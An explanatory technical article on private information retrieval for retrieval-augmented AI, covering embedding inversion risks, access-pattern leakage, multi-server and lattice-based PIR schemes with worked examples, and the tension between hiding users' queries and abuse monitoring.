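# Private information retrieval for retrieval-augmented AI: hiding users' queries from the corpus owner, and what that removes from abuse monitoring

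## What a retrieval service learns from a query, and what it would mean to hide it

Private information retrieval (PIR) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a user fetch a record from a server without its operator learning which one. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues posed the problem in 1995 in *Private Information Retrieval*. One of their examples was an investor who wants to look up a stock's price without revealing which stock it is. Until recently, the protocols were too slow for large databases.

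Much of the current interest in PIR comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched from a corpus when the question is asked. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu et al., 2026) traces the technique to a Facebook research team in 2020. RAG gives a model access to facts that are newer or more specialised than its training data, but it also sends the user's question to whoever runs the corpus. PIR could keep that question private. However, some operators read queries to catch people who are planning harm, and PIR would hide those queries too. This inspection of usage, by software and by people, is called abuse monitoring, and any case for private retrieval has to address it.

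### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a patient types, "Can I take St John's wort while I am on dolutegravir for HIV?" St John's wort, a herbal remedy that people take for low mood, can lower the level of dolutegravir in the blood. Three parties handle the question. The client is the patient's software. The corpus owner holds the documents, here drug leaflets and interaction reports, and runs the retrieval server. The model host runs the language model that writes the answer, and may be the same company as the corpus owner.

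Before any query arrives, the corpus owner cuts the documents into passages short enough to stay on one subject and long enough to make sense alone. It then computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers representing the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the search can match a question to passages by words, by meaning, or by both.

Search by words is called sparse retrieval. The server keeps an inverted index, a dictionary that maps each word to the documents containing it. It looks up the words of the question and adds up a score for each document, giving rare words more weight than common ones. BM25 is a widely used formula for this. In the patient's question, "dolutegravir" would contribute most to the score because few leaflets contain it, and it also reveals the most about the patient.

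Dense retrieval matches passages to the question by meaning. An embedding model turns the question into a vector **q**, and the server looks for the passages whose vectors **d** have the highest cosine similarity to it, (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖). A passage about herbal antidepressants and HIV treatment can rank highly even if it shares almost no words with the question. Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PILLAR* that embeddings often miss specialist terms, while word matching misses synonyms. Most current systems therefore combine the two methods. Many add a reranker, a slower model that compares the question with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. The question and those passages then go into a prompt, which the model host's model answers.

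Normally, the corpus owner receives either the exact question or its embedding. It also knows which passages the search returned, which account asked, and when. The model host sees the question and the passages in full, and private retrieval does not change that.

How much of this the corpus owner keeps depends on its settings. According to Microsoft's *Monitor query requests in Azure AI Search*, an operator who turns on resource logging gets a table with each query string, the index it went to and the number of documents found. O'Regan (2025) asked in *Azure AI Search*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, whether the service stores query text by default. A Microsoft employee replied that it does not unless the operator configures it to. The patient has no way to check whether the operator has done so. De Faveri, Faggioli and colleagues note in *Privacy Preserving Information Retrieval*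 that once a log exists, thieves can steal it, an employee can read it and blackmail the people in it, and the company can build profiles from it. An abuse team would search the same log.

### Why sending an embedding does not hide the question

A client could compute the embedding itself and send only the numbers, but this isn't safe, because embedding inversion can reconstruct the text from them. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, note that people often assume it is safe because the numbers mean nothing to a human reader.

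The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. An inverter, a language model that the attacker trains on pairs of texts and embeddings, makes a first guess at the text. A corrector then takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The correction step repeats until the similarity to the target stops rising. During the attack itself, the attacker only needs to be able to call the embedding model.

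In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried vec2text on two commercial embedding models, from OpenAI and Mistral, and on GTR-base, an older open one. They trained the attack on about 8.8 million short web passages, then tested it on 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was between 60 and 80 characters long (the patient's question has 61), and the attack was allowed at most five rounds of correction. The table gives the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces.

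| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General prompts | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general prompts | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Many of the misses were near misses. On a standard measure of text similarity, every prose category averaged above 87 out of 100 for all three models.

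The 47.4% may overstate how much the embedding reveals. Elaasar and Lopes picked the health prompts by keyword from a public collection, and many may follow a template such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete largely from patterns learned in training. They ran no control without the embedding, so its contribution to the recovery is unknown. They also did not measure how often specific names or numbers are recovered, and what matters to the patient is one drug name. However, their attack used a narrow search, and a stronger attack might recover more. In the strongest setting that Morris and colleagues reported, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

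Who the attacker is matters more than the exact rate. Raelijohn and colleagues compared six inversion attacks and found that each needs either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts or embeddings from it. These are hard for an outside thief to get, but the corpus owner already has them, because it chose the embedding model and ran its whole corpus through it. Training vec2text for one embedding model took Elaasar and Lopes at most about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

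*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSInvert, an attack that works on any text embedding model without a purpose-trained inverter. A general language model proposes candidate texts, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target and uses them to start the next round. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ZSInvert's search stages against 100 web passages and counted a reconstruction as a success if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original's. They found that 92% succeeded. These reconstructions recovered the gist of the text. For example, one for a passage about the "U.S. High School Bowling Foundation" named it the "US Bowling Foundation" and kept its nonprofit status but omitted the high schools.

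Even the gist of the query reveals too much about the patient. A corpus owner who only wants to know whether a query concerns HIV doesn't need to invert the vector, because its own search has just matched it to a set of HIV leaflets.

### Whose corpus it is, and who the adversary is

Private-retrieval systems differ mainly in who owns the documents, and Hua and colleagues sort them on that basis. In one setting, the corpus is public but is stored on someone else's server, as with published drug leaflets or medical abstracts. Only the user's query needs to be hidden.

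The problem is harder when a proprietary corpus serves outside users, because both sides have something to protect. Users want to keep their queries private, while a publisher of clinical reference works, for example, may charge by the document and so want users to get only what they have paid for.

The third setting is outsourcing, as when a hospital rents cloud storage for its own patient records and searches them there. The person searching and the owner of the data are on the same side, and the adversary is the cloud company. The hospital can therefore encrypt the records under a key that the company never gets. This doesn't work in the other two settings, because the corpus owner can read its own documents. Only those two settings involve a conflict between a user's privacy and the corpus owner's wish to know how people use its corpus.

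Designers usually assume that the server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that the server is persistent, keeping every query and the time between queries indefinitely. This model reasonably describes a company with a reputation to protect and ample storage. It also covers anyone who later obtains the records by theft or court order, since they see only what the server saw. It does not cover a server that breaks the protocol, for instance by returning false results, which requires extra safeguards.

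### Why encrypting the query is not enough

Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it, so a server can compare an encrypted query with its passages without decrypting the query. But if the server then returns passages 812 and 4,012, the corpus owner can see which passages were retrieved, open passage 4,012, and find that it is about dolutegravir. The access pattern, meaning which records a server touches and in what order, can therefore reveal what an encrypted query is about.

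The leak is serious even when the server cannot read the records. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the outsourcing case, in which records and queries are both encrypted and only stable record numbers are visible. The attack links records returned for the same queries, groups them, and matches the groups to topics using only a rough estimate of how common each topic is. On a collection of news articles, it identified the right category for 68.1% of queries, compared with about 26% for the best competing method. Results varied considerably across datasets. *Onyx* (2026) reports that when a search index is stored on disk, the pattern of disk reads can expose both the query and the index, even though both are encrypted.

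So the server's work has to look the same whichever record the client wants, and PIR provides this.

### What PIR guarantees

In the formulation of Chor and colleagues the database is a string *x* of *n* bits, and the client wants the bit at position *i*. The client draws some random bits *r* and computes a query *Q*(*i*, *r*) from them. The server computes a reply from *x* and the query, and the client works out *x*ᵢ from the reply. Real systems fetch whole records instead of single bits, but the requirement is the same. For any two positions *i* and *j*, and any message *q* that the server might receive,

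Pr[*Q*(*i*, *r*) = *q*] = Pr[*Q*(*j*, *r*) = *q*].

If record 4,012 is the dolutegravir leaflet and record 77 is about hay fever tablets, any given message is exactly as likely whichever one the patient requests, so the message is no evidence of which leaflet they wanted. When several servers hold copies of the database, this condition applies to each server separately.

A server can trivially meet the privacy condition by sending the client the whole database every time. That may be sensible for a small public corpus, but it is impractical for a large one. Chor and colleagues showed that no single-server scheme with perfect privacy does essentially better. For a single exchange of messages, the proof starts from the privacy condition, which means that the client might have sent the same query for any of the *n* positions. The reply must therefore contain enough information to recover all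 *n* bits, and to do that for every possible database it must be at least *n* bits long.

There are two ways around this. One is to copy the database to several servers and assume that they do not pool what they receive. The other is to accept a weaker kind of privacy. The equation above describes information-theoretic privacy, which no amount of computing power can break. Computational privacy, the weaker kind, requires only that no feasible computation can tell the two distributions apart, and a single server can provide it with far less communication. It depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. If the server keeps every query, that assumption has to hold for as long as the patient cares about the secret, because someone who solves the problem in twenty years can go back to the stored queries.

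PIR also requires the client to know the number of the record it wants. The patient has only a question, and getting from the question to a record number takes a good deal of extra design.

### What stays visible

PIR hides which record the client fetched and little else. The corpus owner can still see when and how often each client sends queries, and how large the messages are. In the system Hua and colleagues built, the owner also sees the user's authenticated identity and the number of results requested.

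Good design can keep some of this from revealing anything. Nguyen and colleagues fix the number of rounds and the size of every message in advance, so that neither depends on the question. Timing and frequency are harder to disguise, because they depend on what is happening in the user's life. If someone queries a drug-interaction service every night for a week, the service can infer that they have probably started a new medicine, even without reading the queries.

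The corpus owner can also see which corpus a user queries, because PIR hides only which record they retrieve from it. A patient who privately queries a library about HIV therefore still reveals most of what they wanted to hide, whereas querying a general medical library would reveal little. Chor and colleagues describe a deliberate tradeoff of this kind, in which the client names one portion of the database and runs the protocol only on that portion. This reduces the server's work but reveals which portion the client chose.

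The PIR guarantee protects only the client. The definition allows a client to learn more of the database than the record it asked for, and the trivial solution sends it the whole database. That is harmless for public leaflets, but a publisher who sells documents one at a time needs symmetric PIR, which also stops the client from learning anything beyond the records it is entitled to.

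## PIR with several servers that do not share what they see

One way around the single-server limit is to copy the database to non-colluding servers, which do not share the messages they receive. The client sends each server a message that by itself reveals nothing about the query. Chor and colleagues gave the first such schemes in 1995, and practical two-server systems still work this way.

### A worked example with eight bits

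Suppose the database is 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 and the client wants the fourth bit. The scheme uses XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

The client tosses a coin for each of the eight positions and collects those that come up heads, say {2, 3, 7}. It sends that set to the first server. It then adds position 4 if the set lacks it, or removes it if the set contains it, and sends the result, here {2, 3, 4, 7}, to the second server.

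Each server returns the XOR of the bits at the positions it received. The first server's bits are 0, 1 and 1, so it returns 0. The second server's bits are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so it returns 1. The client XORs the two answers and gets 1, which is the fourth bit. The bits at positions 2, 3 and 7 went into both answers, so they cancelled out.

Neither server learns anything about the position the client wants. The coin tosses make each of the 256 subsets of eight positions equally likely to reach the first server. The second server's subset is just as random, because reversing the result of a fair coin toss leaves both outcomes equally likely. Each server would therefore see the same distribution of messages whichever bit the client wanted, so even unlimited computing power would not help it find the position. But if the servers compare their messages, they can see that the subsets differ only at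 position 4.

The same method works for whole records, which each server XORs bit by bit. For a corpus of one million 4-kilobyte passages, the client sends each server one bit per passage, or 125 kilobytes, and gets 4 kilobytes back from each.

### Why one server cannot do this

Chor and colleagues proved that the single-server limit also holds when the client and the server exchange many messages. If fewer than 2ⁿ conversations were possible, two different databases of *n* bits could produce the same one. Because the scheme is private, that conversation could also occur when the client wants a position where the two databases differ. The client would then give the same answer for both, and one answer would be wrong. So at least 2ⁿ conversations must be possible, and it takes *n* bits to tell that many apart.

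The argument fails with two servers because the privacy requirement applies to each server's messages separately. The client can combine its exchanges with both servers, while each server sees only its own exchange.

### Squares and cubes

For a database of single bits, the basic two-server scheme is no better than downloading everything, since the client sends *n* bits to each server. Arranging the data in a grid fixes this. Put the eight bits in two rows of four:

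| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth bit is now in row 1, column 4. The client picks a random subset of columns, say {2, 3}, and sends it to the first server, then sends {2, 3, 4} to the second. Each server computes one XOR per row over the columns it received, so the first returns 1 and 1, and the second returns 0 and 1. XORing the two replies gives 1 and 0, which is the whole of column 4, and the client keeps the top bit. The client and servers exchange 12 bits in total instead of 18. For a square grid of *n* bits, the total is 4√*n*. The client also learns the other bits in the column, so this is not symmetric PIR.

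A cube does better still, though the scheme is easiest to explain with eight servers first. The client picks a random subset of positions along each of the three axes. It then makes a second version of each subset by adding the wanted bit's coordinate if it is absent, or removing it if it is present. There are eight ways to choose one version per axis, and the client sends a different one to each server. Each server returns the XOR of all the bits in the block that its three subsets define. The wanted bit lies in exactly one of the eight blocks. Every other bit lies in an even number of them, so it cancels when the client XORs the eight answers.

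Two servers can replace all eight. Each server holds one combination of subsets, and three of the other combinations differ from it by a single flip in one subset. The position of that flip is hidden from the server, so it computes the answer for every possible position and sends them all. The client picks out the ones it needs. Each subset has *n*^(1/3) positions, and the total communication is 12*n*^(1/3) + 2 bits. For a database of 2³⁰ bits, or about 134 megabytes, that is roughly 1.5 kilobytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for the square.

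### How far communication can fall

For about a decade after 1995, researchers reduced the exponent, but with any fixed number of servers, communication still grew as a power of *n*. *Improved PIR Schemes using Matching Vectors and Derivatives* (Ghasemi, Kopparty and Sudan, 2024) describes how that changed.

The early schemes with more servers encode the database as a polynomial in several variables, and the bit the client wants is the polynomial's value at a certain point. The client draws a random line through that point and asks each server for the polynomial's value at a different point on the line. Each server sees only one random point, so it cannot learn which bit the client wants. Along the line, the polynomial has one variable and a low degree, so the client can work out its value at the wanted point from the servers' few answers.

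In 2007 Sergey Yekhanin found a three-server scheme whose communication grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, assuming there are infinitely many Mersenne primes (primes one less than a power of two). Klim Efremenko removed that assumption two years later. Both schemes replaced the ordinary points with matching vectors, which are lists of numbers chosen so that, in clock arithmetic, the product of two lists is zero only when both belong to the same record. Efremenko's version represents a very large number of records with short lists, which keeps the client's messages short.

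In *2-Server PIR with sub-polynomial communication*, Dvir and Gopi (2014) got the same result with two servers by having each server return derivatives as well as values. A cubic polynomial, for example, has four unknown coefficients. Four servers that each return one value are enough to determine it, but so are two servers that each return a value and a slope. Ghasemi and colleagues found a simpler way to use derivatives and reduced the communication for three servers.

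*Exponentially Fewer-Server PIR from Sparser S-Decoding Polynomials* (Gupte and Ragavan, 2026) has since improved the bounds for four or more servers. Gupte and Ragavan say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro discovered the main theorem and its proof in conversation with them. They had asked it to search for small examples that beat the best known ones, and after more prompting it found a general method. The table shows how many servers each scheme needs for communication that grows roughly like 2 to the power (log *n*)^(1/*r*), where a larger *r* means less communication.

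| *r* | Dvir and Gopi | Ghasemi and colleagues | Gupte and Ragavan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 128 | 54 | 8 |

The result is proved for up to 15 servers. For more than 15, it depends on a plausible conjecture about prime numbers. The bounds for two and three servers have not changed.

In *Fourier Sparsity of Delta Functions and Matching Vector PIRs* (2025), Ghasemi and Kopparty proved a limit on what the known matching vectors can achieve with a given number of servers. The new schemes essentially reach that limit, so further improvement will take a different idea. The best known matching vectors date from 2000. For two servers, the strongest proven lower bound on communication is about 5 log *n* bits, or 150 bits for a database of size 2³⁰, so much better schemes may exist.

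None of this matters much for a retrieval service, because the formulas describe growth and omit factors that can be large at realistic sizes. Some of Gupte and Ragavan's explicit constructions use primes about a million bits long. A corpus owner would also struggle to find even two independent operators, let alone eight.

### The least a client must download

When records are long, the download matters more than the query. Sun and Jafar (2016), in *The Capacity of Private Information Retrieval*, worked out the best possible ratio between the size of the wanted record and the total download. They called this ratio the capacity. For *N* servers and *K* records it is

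(1 + 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + … + 1/*N*^(*K*−1))⁻¹.

With two servers and two records, this is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so the client downloads one and a half times the length of the record.

A small example shows how a client can reach that figure. Suppose records A and B have four parts each, and the client wants A. It first privately shuffles the order of the parts within each record. It then asks the first server for a₁, b₁ and the XOR of a₃ and b₂, and the second for a₂, b₂ and the XOR of a₄ and b₁. The client uses b₂ from the second server to recover a₃, and b₁ from the first to recover a₄. It has downloaded the equivalent of six parts to get the four parts of A. Each server receives a request for one random part of each record and the XOR of another part of each, which would look the same if the client wanted B.

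As the number of records grows, the capacity falls towards 1 − 1/*N*, which is one half for two servers. The basic XOR scheme already achieves one half, because each server returns an answer as long as one record. For a corpus of a million passages, a better scheme could hardly reduce the download, but it could still shorten the 125-kilobyte query.

### Distributed point functions

In 2014, Niv Gilboa and Yuval Ishai introduced distributed point functions, which shrink that query. A point function equals 1 at one chosen position and 0 everywhere else. A distributed point function splits it into two short keys. Each server expands its key into a long string of bits, and the two strings differ only at the chosen position. The keys are therefore a compressed version of the two subsets in the basic scheme.

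The usual construction is a binary tree with one leaf for each record. Every node of the tree carries a seed, which is a random-looking number of about 128 bits, and a single control bit. A pseudorandom generator turns the seed at a node into seeds and control bits for its two children. Each server builds its own copy of the tree from its key, and the client arranges two things:

- On the path from the root to the wanted leaf, the two servers hold unrelated seeds and opposite control bits.
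- Everywhere else, they hold identical seeds and identical control bits.

At the root, the client only has to give the servers different random seeds and set one server's control bit to 0 and the other's to 1. One level down, one child is on the path and the other is off it. Both children's seeds differ between the servers because they were generated from different parent seeds, so the client has to make the seeds match at the child off the path.

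The client does this with a correction, a short string that it puts in both keys. A server XORs the correction into a node's children only if the node's control bit is 1. At each node on the path, exactly one server has a control bit of 1, so only that server applies the correction. The client knows both seeds, so it can choose a correction that makes the servers' seeds and control bits equal at the child off the path and keeps their control bits opposite at the child on the path. Once a branch has left the path, either both servers apply each later correction or neither does, so their copies of that branch stay identical down to the leaves.

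The control bits at the leaves specify the subset. Each server XORs the records whose leaf has a 1 and returns the result, and the client combines the two answers as before.

Each key contains one starting seed and one correction per level. A million records need 20 levels, so with 128-bit seeds and corrections of 130 bits, a key takes 128 + 20 × 130 = 2,728 bits. That is about 340 bytes, where the plain subset took 125 kilobytes. (For the eight-bit database, the key would be far longer than the subset.)

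Using keys makes privacy computational, whereas the plain XOR scheme relies on no computational assumption. There are far fewer keys than subsets, so a server with unlimited computing power could try every seed the other server might hold and see which positions fit the corrections in its own key. An ordinary server cannot do this if the pseudorandom generator is sound. *Retrieve-Compute PIR and Its Applications* (Applebaum and Shechter, 2026) describes this as a minimal assumption, because it needs only the basic tools of symmetric encryption. Single-server PIR mostly relies on lattice problems, whose security is less certain. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had found a new theoretical route to breaking two lattice-based forms of encryption.

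### What the servers have to compute

Short keys do not reduce the servers' main work, which is reading the corpus. *Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval from Modular Forms* (Henzinger and Ragavan, 2026) cites a theorem that if the servers store only the database itself, they must read every bit of it for every query. Skipping a record would reveal to the server that the client did not want it.

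Speed therefore depends largely on how fast a machine can read its memory. The million passages above take up 4 gigabytes, so a server that processes 10 gigabytes a second would need 0.4 seconds for each query, and the second server would have to do the same work. An ordinary index search reads a tiny fraction of the data.

Preparing the data in advance avoids the full scan. *Two-Server Private Information Retrieval in Sublinear Time* (2026) describes a prototype in which the servers made 2,560 times fewer memory accesses than a scan would need. But they sent back 4.4 megabytes per query, which is a lot for one passage.

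### Who would run the second server

All of these schemes fail completely if the two servers compare messages. Chor and colleagues argued that the servers would not dare to do so, because being caught would ruin them, as it would ruin a bank caught in fraud. They added that a user with more to lose than the servers should not rely on the servers keeping apart.

The comparison with a bank is generous, because a bank's customers can notice missing money, while a PIR client gets correct answers whether or not the servers collude. Exposing collusion would take an internal audit or a whistleblower. The servers also don't need to collude while the query is running. If both keep their messages, anyone who obtains both logs years later can match them up and recover the record number from every query.

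The assumption that the servers don't share what they see may still be reasonable for a public corpus. A university library and a foreign health agency could each host the same drug leaflets, and neither has much reason to help the other spy on patients. But they would need to coordinate updates. If one has a new version of a leaflet and the other has the old one, the two versions no longer cancel, and about half of all queries for other leaflets return garbage.

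This arrangement is much harder to set up for a proprietary corpus. The publisher has to give its entire product to another organisation and trust it not to leak or resell it. The publisher will want a strict contract and the right to inspect the other organisation's systems, but the more control it has, the less reason a patient has to believe that the second server is independent. Applebaum and Shechter call it almost paradoxical to expect one untrusted party to set up two servers that do not collude.

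If the publisher instead rents two machines from cloud companies, Applebaum and Shechter point out that the client must trust that the software has no hidden channel between the machines and that the publisher cannot log what happens inside them. If both machines are rented from the same cloud company, that company may also be able to observe both.

One proposal makes the second server too simple to collude. It only hands out requested pieces of an encoded copy of the database, as a code repository or file-hosting service already does. The publisher runs the other server, which does the computing. Some storage services let outsiders check that access logging is off. This helps against a publisher that wants to see the logs, but the client still has to trust the storage company. The encoding is public and isn't meant to hide the documents, so the design suits open corpora better than paid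 ones. For now it is mainly a theoretical result, because the encoded copy grows very quickly as communication shrinks.

Adding servers can protect against partial collusion. Some schemes with *k* servers stay private even if *k* − 1 of them pool their messages, although they usually need more communication. These schemes don't help if one company controls all the servers.

Legal orders can defeat the assumption that the servers don't share what they see, even if neither operator is willing to cheat. An order to one operator yields only random-looking subsets or keys. Orders to both operators, or a single order to a company that runs both servers, yield every query that both logs still contain. Putting the servers in different countries makes this harder, and so does deleting messages promptly, which only one of the two operators needs to do. However, a court could order that operator to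 start keeping them, and the client would have no way of knowing.

This weakness could also be useful for abuse monitoring. If police already suspect a user, two operators that have kept the messages they received could combine their logs to recover that user's queries, under a procedure agreed in advance. They could not search the logs for suspicious queries without recovering everyone's. Even this targeted use would require both operators to store every user's messages, so a thief who copied both logs could recover every query.

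## PIR with a single server

In a single-server scheme, the client relies on encryption instead of trusting two companies to keep their logs apart. Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky published the first such scheme in 1997, in *Replication Is Not Needed*.

### An encrypted selection vector

The server arranges the database in a square grid. To request an entry in column 3, the client makes a list with one number per column, with a 1 in third place and a 0 everywhere else. It encrypts each number separately and sends the encrypted list to the server.

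The encryption has to be linearly homomorphic, which means that anyone can add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, and get a correct encryption of the result without the key. For each row of the grid, the server multiplies every entry by the encrypted number for its column and adds up the products. Every product except the third is an encryption of zero, so the total is an encryption of the row's third entry. The server sends back one total per row, and the client decrypts the total for the row it wants.

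Encrypting the query avoids the impossibility proof of Chor and colleagues, which assumes that a query could equally well have come from a client who wanted any other position. Here the query is an encrypted list that matches only one column of the database, and a server with unlimited computing power could work out which. The reply therefore doesn't need to contain the whole database, but the privacy is only computational.

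In the 1997 scheme, the database consists of bits, and the client encrypts with a large number *m*, the product of two secret primes. It represents a 0 by a perfect square in clock arithmetic modulo *m*, and a 1 by a non-square. Someone who knows the primes can easily tell the two apart, but nobody knows a fast way to do it without them. For each row, the server multiplies the client's numbers for the columns where the row has a 1. The product is a non-square only if the row has a 1 in the column the client wants.

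For a database of *n* bits, the client sends √*n* encrypted numbers and gets √*n* back, although it needs only one of them. Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky therefore added a second layer, in which the server treats its reply as a new database and the client privately fetches one number from it. With enough layers, communication grows as slowly as any chosen power of *n*. But each layer encrypts numbers that are already encrypted, which makes them longer.

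### When downloading everything was faster

Ten years later, in *On the Computational Practicality of Private Information Retrieval* (2007), Radu Sion and Bogdan Carbunar showed that these single-server schemes were impractical because they took orders of magnitude longer than sending the client the whole database. They expected this to remain true on ordinary hardware for the foreseeable future.

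Private retrieval saves time only if the server can process the database faster than the client's connection could deliver it. The early schemes were too slow because, for every small piece of data, the server had to do arithmetic on numbers more than a thousand bits long. In *One Server for the Price of Two*, Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023) report a throughput (database size divided by the time the server takes to answer one query) of 0.131 megabytes a second for the 1997 design with Paillier encryption, a later homomorphic scheme. At that speed, a query to a 1-gigabyte database takes more than two hours, while a 100-megabit connection could download the whole database in about a minute and a half.

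Lattice-based encryption made single-server PIR much faster, because most of the server's work became arithmetic on numbers small enough for a processor to handle directly. XPIR, an early lattice scheme, reached 142 megabytes a second, which is faster than most home connections. SimplePIR, which Henzinger and colleagues introduced, reached 10,305 megabytes a second on a single processor core, nearly 80,000 times the speed of the 1997 design.

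### Learning with errors

SimplePIR's security rests on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Take a secret list **s** of *n* numbers and a public random matrix **A**, and compute

**b** = **As** + **e** (mod *q*),

where **e** is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could recover **s** from **A** and **b** by solving the linear equations, as students do at school. With the errors, each step of that method combines equations and makes the errors larger, until they swamp the solution. The LWE assumption is that no feasible computation can tell **b** from a list of completely random numbers.

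Regev turned this into an encryption scheme. To encrypt a number μ between 0 and *p* − 1, the client draws a random list **a** and a small error *e*, and computes

*c* = **a** · **s** + *e* + Δμ (mod *q*), where Δ is *q*/*p* rounded down.

The ciphertext is the pair (**a**, *c*). Someone who knows **s** can subtract **a** · **s** from *c*, which leaves Δμ plus the error, and then round to the nearest multiple of Δ to recover μ. Adding two ciphertexts adds their messages, so the scheme is linearly homomorphic, but it also adds their errors.

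### SimplePIR step by step

SimplePIR stores a database of *N* small numbers as a square matrix **D** with √*N* rows and √*N* columns. It works as follows:

1. Before any queries arrive, the server computes **H** = **DA** and publishes it. This matrix is the hint, and each client downloads it once. All clients share the same **A**, which they can generate from a short seed.
2. To fetch the entry in row *i* and column *j*, the client draws a new secret **s** and new errors **e**. It sends **As** + **e** + Δ**u**, where **u** has a 1 in place *j* and 0 everywhere else.
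3. The server multiplies **D** by this list and returns the result.
4. The client takes entry *i* of the reply, subtracts row *i* of the hint multiplied by **s**, and rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ.

The last step works because

**D**(**As** + **e** + Δ**u**) = **Hs** + **De** + Δ**Du**.

The client knows **H** and **s**, so it can remove the first term. Rounding removes the second term, the accumulated noise. The third term is column *j* of the database, scaled up by Δ.

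The hint makes SimplePIR fast. A Regev ciphertext consists of the random list **a**, which has about a thousand numbers, and the single number *c*. Processing whole ciphertexts would take the server about a thousand times as much work as processing only *c*. But the random lists don't depend on what the client wants, so the server can process them in advance, once for everyone, which moves 99.9% of the work out of the query. *FrodoPIR*, by Davidson, Pestana and Celi, presents an essentially identical scheme that they designed independently. For a million 1-kilobyte records, they report a response in under a second and a cost of about a dollar per 100,000 queries.

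Clients can safely share **A**, but they must never reuse **s**. If a client used the same **s** for two queries, the server could subtract one query from the other. The **As** terms would cancel, leaving small errors plus a large positive number at one requested column and a large negative number at the other.

### A toy example

In this example, the database is nine digits, so *p* = 10. All arithmetic is modulo *q* = 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits, and Δ is 100. To keep the sums short, the secret is a single number, so **A** has only one number for each column of the database.

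| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 472 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 275 |
| **A** | 317 | 582 | 946 | |

The hint for row 2, for example, is 2 × 317 + 8 × 582 + 5 × 946 = 10,020, which leaves 20.

Suppose the client wants the 5 in row 2, column 3. It picks the secret 271 and the errors 2, −1 and 3, and computes:

- Column 1: 317 × 271 + 2 = 85,909, which leaves 909.
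- Column 2: 582 × 271 − 1 = 157,721, which leaves 721.
- Column 3: 946 × 271 + 3 + 100 = 256,469, which leaves 469.

The client sends 909, 721 and 469. Only the third number contains the extra 100, but all three look random. For row 2, the server computes 2 × 909 + 8 × 721 + 5 × 469 = 9,931 and returns 931. It does the same for the other rows and returns 640 and 158.

The client now computes 931 − 20 × 271 = −4,489, which is 511 modulo 1,000. The nearest multiple of 100 is 500, so the answer is 5. The leftover 11 is the noise, 2 × 2 + 8 × (−1) + 5 × 3.

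Without the errors, the client would have sent 907, 722 and 466, and the server could have found the wanted column easily. Only one secret, 271, turns 317 into a number ending in 907. It also gives 722 for the second column, but it gives 366 for the third, where the client sent 466. The extra 100 gives column 3 away. (Even with errors, a server could break this toy version by trying all 1,000 secrets. In the real scheme, the secret is a list of 1,024 numbers, each with about four billion possible values.)

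### Why the noise must stay below a threshold

The client rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ, so it gets the right answer only if the total noise is smaller than Δ/2, or 50 in the example. Suppose the errors had been 9, −2 and 10. Each is much smaller than 50, but the server multiplies them by the entries in row 2 and adds the results, giving 2 × 9 + 8 × (−2) + 5 × 10 = 52. The client would get 552, round it to 600 and decode the digit as 6, with no sign of the error.

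A real database has tens of thousands of columns, so the noise has many more terms. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the total typically grows with the square root of the number of terms. Akhavan Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *ZipPIR*, a later scheme built on SimplePIR, give an explicit condition. If the errors have standard deviation σ and the sum has *d* terms, decryption fails with probability at most δ as long as

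*q*/*p* > 2*p*σ√(2*d* ln(2/δ)).

Storing the entries as numbers from −*p*/2 to *p*/2 halves the right-hand side. SimplePIR uses *q* = 2³², σ = 6.4 and δ = 2⁻⁴⁰. For a database of 2³⁰ entries, *d* is 2¹⁵, and the resulting condition allows *p* up to 701, the value Henzinger and colleagues use. For 2⁴² entries, they have to reduce *p* to 247. Each entry therefore holds about eight to ten bits, and slightly fewer as the database grows.

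### Fetching whole passages

A passage is far longer than a ten-bit entry, so SimplePIR stores each long record as a stack of entries in one column. The server's reply already covers the whole column, and the client decrypts every entry in the stack.

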